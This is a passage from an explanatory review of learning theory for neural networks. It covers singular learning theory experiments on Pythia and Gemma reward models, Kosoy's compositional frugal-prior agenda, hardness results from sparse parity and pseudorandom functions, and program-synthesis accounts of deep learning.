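Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large language model, so researchers estimate it. Starting from the trained weights, they take random steps biased towards low loss and towards the starting point, and measure how much the loss rises on average. They then multiply that rise by the number of samples and a scaling factor to get the estimate.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested such estimates on Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from throughout their training. The largest model they tested has 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded each model's weights to fewer and fewer allowed values until its loss had risen by 0.5. Models with higher estimated coefficients should tolerate less rounding, and they did. Over much of training, the relation between the estimate and the compression threshold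 was nearly linear, with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit.

They also proved that, when the model can express the truth, there is a code that transmits the data with an excess length equal to Watanabe's complexity penalty plus a bounded term. This resembles the link Kosoy hoped for between λ and an independent measure of simplicity. It falls short because the code gives short descriptions to whatever functions take up a lot of that particular model's weight space. For a network with scrambled inputs, the code would give equally short descriptions to scrambled versions of those functions.

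The experiment does not settle either of Murfet's questions. It compares two ways of measuring how much disturbance a model's weights can tolerate, and the two would probably agree to some extent whether or not singularities were the cause. A test of the specific question would have to compare different architectures on the same natural data and check whether those with lower coefficients predict new data better.

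In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found that, under the usual settings, the random walk on the one-billion-parameter Pythia model moves each weight by several times its own size and changes the model's predictions. If the pull is strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflects only the pull. Urdshals and colleagues had warned that their own estimates were sensitive to settings and probably differed from the true values. The R² of 0.98 therefore suggests that the estimates track something real, but not that it is λ.

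Ji and colleagues then asked whether the shape of the loss landscape can be used to identify which parts of a network do a particular job. They first used interventions to find the parts of the model that match closing brackets to opening ones, then followed all 144 of the model's components through 154 stages of training. Changes in the steepness of the loss around a component correlated with changes in how much removing it mattered (median partial rank correlation 0.51). Much of this was a trend common to the whole model, and steepness is an ordinary statistical quantity that does not depend on singularities. The result is about how structure forms and does not bear directly on why the model generalises.

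Timaeus researchers have also measured "susceptibilities", which show how a model would respond if a given piece of training data counted for slightly more. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used them to sort the text that a 14-million-parameter Pythia model handles into 510 interpretable clusters, from grammatical patterns to computer code. This result is also about internal structure. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) came closer to generalisation by using susceptibilities to change what a model learns.

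They worked with a reward model, a network that scores answers so that developers can train a chatbot to give better ones. Such models often learn to prefer long and heavily formatted answers, because these are usually preferred in the training data. For a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, they calculated how each pair of answers in the training data affected this bias. They then reweighted the pairs and retrained the model. On test cases where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent. Where the better answer has the more elaborate style, accuracy fell by 14 points, which they had also aimed for. Overall accuracy barely changed.

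The team set the target using the same benchmark that supplied these scores, so part of the gain is expected. On another benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Still, they changed whether a large network trained on natural data learned a rule based on style or one based on substance, and a practical theory of generalisation ought to make that possible. They did not explain why networks usually learn useful rules without such help, and their method relies on correlations across the posterior, which exist with or without singularities. The new weights also worked on Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly on Meta's Llama 3.1, so they probably capture something about the data and not only about the network that produced them.

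## Kosoy's conjecture: compositional structure and efficient learning

Kosoy's own explanation of why deep learning works starts from the data and how much computation it takes to learn from them. It addresses the question Murfet left open of why neural networks in particular do well on natural data. In the interview with Petillo, Kosoy began with "no-go theorems", which show that for some data, neither gradient descent nor any other algorithm can find a good model in a reasonable time, even if the network could express an exactly correct one. A second neural network can generate such data.

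Yet deep learning succeeds on text, sound, images and many other kinds of data. Kosoy concluded that the world must have some property that makes it learnable, and that the property should have a simple mathematical description because it holds across such different data. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since text and images might be learnable for different reasons. Kosoy speculated that the property has to do with compositionality. We can often describe the world well as a collection of parts, and can often study one scale of space or time without following every detail at the others, as when forecasters predict the weather without tracking molecules. Kosoy added that no theory yet explains this.

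### Enough data, too little computation

Sparse parity is a standard example of the gap between data and computation. Each example is a string of n random bits. Its label is the XOR of k of those bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The learner is not given the positions of the k bits.

With n = 30 and k = 3, there are 4,060 possible sets of bits. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so 12 examples carry about enough information to single out the right set. After 20, the chance that any wrong set survives is below 0.4 per cent. An ideal Bayesian learner would compare all 4,060 sets. A network trained by gradient descent needs on the order of n^k steps, here 27,000 up to a constant factor. That result is from Barak and colleagues, as summarised by a commenter on Furman's 2026 essay *Deep learning as program synthesis*. With k = 10, the information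 needed only doubles, to about 25 examples, while n^k rises to about 590 trillion.

Gradient descent can make some progress because the first gradients contain a little information about which bits matter. In the case the commenter describes, all of a ReLU unit's incoming weights start at one, so the unit is on when most of the bits are. A majority vote correlates slightly with the parity of a small group of k bits, and the correlation shrinks exponentially as k grows. The weights on the relevant bits therefore get slightly different gradients from the rest, but the difference quickly becomes too small to detect as k grows.

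Sparse parity is hard for gradient descent but not for every algorithm. If the labels contain no errors, each example is a linear equation modulo 2, and a computer can solve thirty or so of those in an instant. To support the stronger claim that no efficient algorithm can learn some functions, Furman uses pseudorandom functions. Anyone with such a function's secret key can compute it quickly, but without the key no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from coin flips. A learner that predicted the outputs better than chance could distinguish them from coin flips, so it cannot run in polynomial time. This argument assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert.

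If the key has 128 bits, slightly more than 128 one-bit outputs are enough to identify it, but trying every key could take 2^128 attempts, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A network of moderate size can encode the key in its weights, so a Bayesian learner with unlimited computation would find the right function from a modest amount of data. Watanabe's learning coefficient, λ, would not reflect the difficulty of the search. For any function the model can express, λ is at most half the number of weights, while the search grows exponentially with the length of the key.

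Furman also mentions that what a network learns early in gradient training affects what it can learn later, whereas an ideal posterior depends only on the prior and the data, regardless of the data's order.

Some researchers doubt that there is much to explain. Wilson (2025) argues in *Position* that neural networks' generalisation is neither unique to them nor particularly mysterious, because long-standing bounds already account for it. One of these, the countable hypothesis bound, is tighter for rules with shorter descriptions. For example, if a rule that takes 10,000 bits to write down fits a million random examples perfectly, then with 99 per cent confidence its error rate on new examples is below 0.7 per cent. But the bound applies just as well to a pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key, which no efficient learner can find. The bound therefore explains why a short rule that fits the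 data will generalise, but not why training finds such a rule, which is what Kosoy wants to know.

### Which kind of composition?

The hardness results also limit what Kosoy can mean by compositionality. Tomaso Poggio, a learning theorist at MIT, independently arrived at a similar idea. In *A Perspective*, Poggio (2026) argues that any efficiently computable function breaks down into simple functions with only a few inputs each, which feed into one another without loops. A deep network with few connections can approximate such a function. Danhofer, Poggio and colleagues made a similar case in a 2025 position paper, where they called the property compositional sparsity.

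A single table of the parity of 30 bits needs 2^30 rows, which is over a billion, but a chain of 29 two-input XOR gates computes the same function with 29 tables of four rows each, or 116 rows in total. This saving helps explain how a network of practical size can represent a function of many inputs. Furman also cites as evidence theorems showing that some functions need exponentially many weights in a shallow network but only polynomially many in a deep one. These tend to be functions that one computes step by step.

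Poggio also uses compositional sparsity to explain why training is tractable, but the hardness results are a serious objection to that explanation. Sparse parity can be computed by a short chain of gates, yet gradient descent learns it slowly. Pseudorandom functions are efficient to compute by definition, so they are compositionally sparse too, and no efficient algorithm can learn them. Danhofer and colleagues themselves listed learnability and optimisation among the open questions.

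So if Kosoy is right, the world must be compositional in some narrower sense. The commenter who described the parity result also recalled an experiment that may hint at what that sense is. Researchers trained networks on the XOR of k simple image-classification tasks, something like judging the angle of a line. When the networks received only the final answer, they learned the task only up to about k = 4. When they also received an intermediate target for a single task, they learned it up to about k = 20. The composition was the same in both cases, but in the second the training signal included the answer to one of the parts.

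A network may be able to learn the parts of natural data without separate training targets for them. Detecting edges helps it recognise wheels, faces and buildings, so learning to detect edges may lower the loss a little before the network can recognise any of these objects reliably. Separate scales would help in the same way if each scale has regularities that a learner can pick up by itself. Kosoy did not make this argument in the interview. A conjecture of this kind would at least exclude pseudorandom functions, because their intermediate steps produce no pattern that an efficient learner could use.

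### The frugal universal prior

Kosoy's agenda turns the idea into a mathematical target, the frugal universal prior. Besides favouring simple hypotheses and being rich enough for the real world, it has to meet two requirements from *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*:

- For each hypothesis, an agent can find a nearly optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of its history and of the hypothesis's description.
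- If there are no traps, an efficient algorithm can learn with low regret, which is the reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the truth from the start.

Tabular models are not rich enough. A tabular Markov decision process lists every state of the world and, for each action, the probability of moving from each state to every other. Planning time and the data needed for learning both grow with the number of states. Ten objects with ten states each have 10^10 joint states, so the table for a single action has 10^20 entries. If the objects do not affect one another, the same information fits in ten tables of 100 entries each, or 1,000 entries in total. A realistic learner has to exploit such structure, and Kosoy wants a compositional language for describing it.

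AIXI already uses a compositional language, computer programs, but this language is too powerful. Kosoy suggests that limiting the programs' running time does not help enough because the limit may be unrelated to how the language builds programs out of parts.

Richness also conflicts with easy learning. Under the cryptographic assumption, a language that gives a short description to every efficient computation will include pseudorandom functions, so no efficient algorithm can learn everything in it. Because the real world contains encrypted files, a frugal prior cannot contain an exact model of everything in the world. This is the problem of nonrealizability again, and Kosoy says the prior may have to be infra-Bayesian.

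An agent may also need many attempts to learn something, no matter how much computation it has. Kosoy describes a game in which the agent gets a reward only after entering the right password. A 20-bit password takes only 20 bits to describe and 20 key presses to enter, but if the agent learns nothing from a failed attempt except that it was wrong, it needs about half a million attempts on average. So a regret bound cannot depend only on the length of a hypothesis's description and the time it takes to get from one state to another.

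### Two candidate languages

Compositional polytope-MDPs, the first of Kosoy's candidates, have two operations. One joins parts that do not interact and change at their own times. The other, a time hierarchy, nests fast processes inside slower ones. An agent can compute the optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the description, as the frugal universal prior requires. The hierarchy also gives a natural definition of instrumental values, which are things an agent wants only for what they lead to. In 2023 Kosoy still hoped to prove regret bounds for the language and to add more operations, which it probably needs because objects that change at similar speeds often affect one another.

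String machines, the other main candidate, generalise finite automata, which read symbols one at a time and have a limited number of states. In *Time complexity for deterministic string machines* (2024), Cataltepe and Kosoy point out that earlier algorithms for learning automata become slower as the number of states grows, and that a short description can require exponentially many states. Take the rule "accept if the twentieth symbol from the end is a 1". An automaton that reads bits has to store the last twenty, which takes 2^20 states, or about a million. But an engineer could implement the rule with a chain of twenty one-bit memories, each passing its contents to the next. String machines are meant to capture descriptions of this kind. They are diagrams of boxes joined by wires, with a precise meaning in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things compose.

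According to the forum summary of *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, the first version of the framework could not limit running time independently of how the machine was represented, and the output could grow exponentially with the input. To address this, Cataltepe and Kosoy added "filters", which attach a measure of size to whatever a machine handles and require its operations to respect the ordering of sizes. They then proved results about running time for machines with finitely many states. This is a useful first step, but running a hypothesis is much easier than planning with it or finding the right one among exponentially many.

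Progress since then has been limited, partly by money. In *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (2025), Kosoy offered string machines and "compositional control theory" as project topics, but the programme did not go ahead that year because it lacked funding. The application to hire a third researcher, which raised nothing, lists "compositional learning theory" first among the group's main interests. Kosoy expects this theory to show how composition can exponentially reduce both the data and the computation that learners need. The papers Kosoy announced on the forum in 2024 and 2025 concern other parts of the agenda, mainly infra-Bayesianism. In Manifund's *Theoretical research of inductive reasoning building on LTA*, another researcher proposes to build on the compositional languages by looking for a more informative measure of simplicity than the length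 of the shortest program, which no algorithm can compute.

Researchers could also use the candidate languages to test Kosoy's suggestion that transformers already learn with some frugal universal prior. They could generate data from hypotheses with short and long descriptions in one of the languages, and check whether a transformer needs less training on the short ones. A strong relationship between description length and the amount of training needed would suggest that the language resembles the transformer's inductive bias, while a weak one would count against that language but not against the general idea.

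### How this differs from singular learning theory

Singular learning theory describes the posterior over the weights of an already chosen model, such as a transformer, whereas Kosoy starts with a list of requirements and looks for a class of hypotheses that meets them. As a result, singular learning theory can supply theorems and estimates for networks that people use, but nobody has yet defined the prior Kosoy wants to study.

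Watanabe's λ/n result is similar to the guarantees Kosoy wants. It holds for every true distribution that the model can express, so it is a kind of frequentist guarantee. But it applies only in the limit of unlimited data, and Kosoy wants bounds for a limited amount of experience.

The difference is greatest over computation, which Watanabe's theorems leave out and Kosoy's definition of the frugal universal prior limits to polynomial time.

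Because Watanabe's learner takes no actions, singular learning theory also has no counterpart to the password game, in which what the agent learns depends on what it tries. A reader of Kosoy's 2025 announcement asked whether generalising the theory to reinforcement learning might connect the two programmes, but had received no reply eight months later.

### Programs as a possible bridge

Furman tries to connect singular learning theory with compositional structure in an essay proposing that deep learning works because it is a tractable form of program synthesis, a search for simple programs that explain the data. Furman uses "program" to mean a computation composed of simple pieces with few inputs each, much as Poggio does. Furman says the program synthesis idea is common among researchers at leading AI companies, and credits Murfet and Murfet's students with the mathematical ideas for making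 it precise.

The best evidence comes from networks whose internal workings researchers have examined. In one experiment, a small transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113 from about 30 per cent of the possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but did no better than chance on the others. Much later, over a few thousand training steps, it began to get those right too. Researchers found from its weights that it had learned to place the numbers around a circle and add them by adding angles. In an image classifier, researchers found a detector for dog heads that combined detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The classifier also used the same edge detectors to recognise many different objects.

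These cases show that networks can learn compositional solutions, but not that they usually do. Furman concedes that such clean results are rare. The essay compares researchers who study neurons one by one to neuroscientists trying to understand an arcade game's processor by disabling single transistors. Their results would look messy even though the processor was running a program. This comparison gives a fair reason not to reject the hypothesis yet, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

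Singular learning theory is relevant because programs are discrete and weights are continuous. One can move smoothly from weights that implement one program to weights that implement another, with no obvious point where the program changes. Singularities might provide such a point, because switching a unit on or off can add or remove a piece of a program without changing the network's number of weights. Furman points to work that tries to make the link between programs and singularities exact for a toy learning machine. If this worked for real architectures, the learning coefficient might measure the complexity of the program that a network has learned, which would be the kind of link Kosoy hoped for in the 2024 review.

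In a related attempt, *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius reduces concepts from singular learning theory to statements about program length. Lucius concludes that fitting a large function by local optimisation may approximate Solomonoff's ideal learner with little compute, provided the function can act as a rough universal computer with limited resources. Lucius admits that the derivation involves a lot of hand waving.

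Neither attempt yet explains efficient learning. Furman describes the search as covering essentially every function that a computer can compute efficiently, a class that includes pseudorandom functions. A learner that reliably found the shortest program in this class would have to recover secret keys, which gradient descent cannot do. Furman accepts this, and guesses in the comments that a Bayesian account may be about 80 per cent of the explanation and that the rest depends on how training moves through weight space.

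To explain the rest, the essay suggests that simpler programs lie on the way to more complex ones that share parts with them, so gradient descent can build a program up piece by piece. That would fit the XOR experiment, in which networks got much further with an intermediate target. But this explanation depends on the paths between solutions, which learning coefficients do not describe, as the earlier example of two valleys separated by a ridge shows.

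Another commenter objected that a general preference for simple programs does not explain why the choice of architecture and data augmentation affect generalisation so much. One possible reply is that each architecture favours its own compositional language, and some of these languages suit the world better than others. In that case, a theory of deep learning would reveal a different prior for each architecture, and Kosoy would still need to explain why the transformer's prior should be close to universal.
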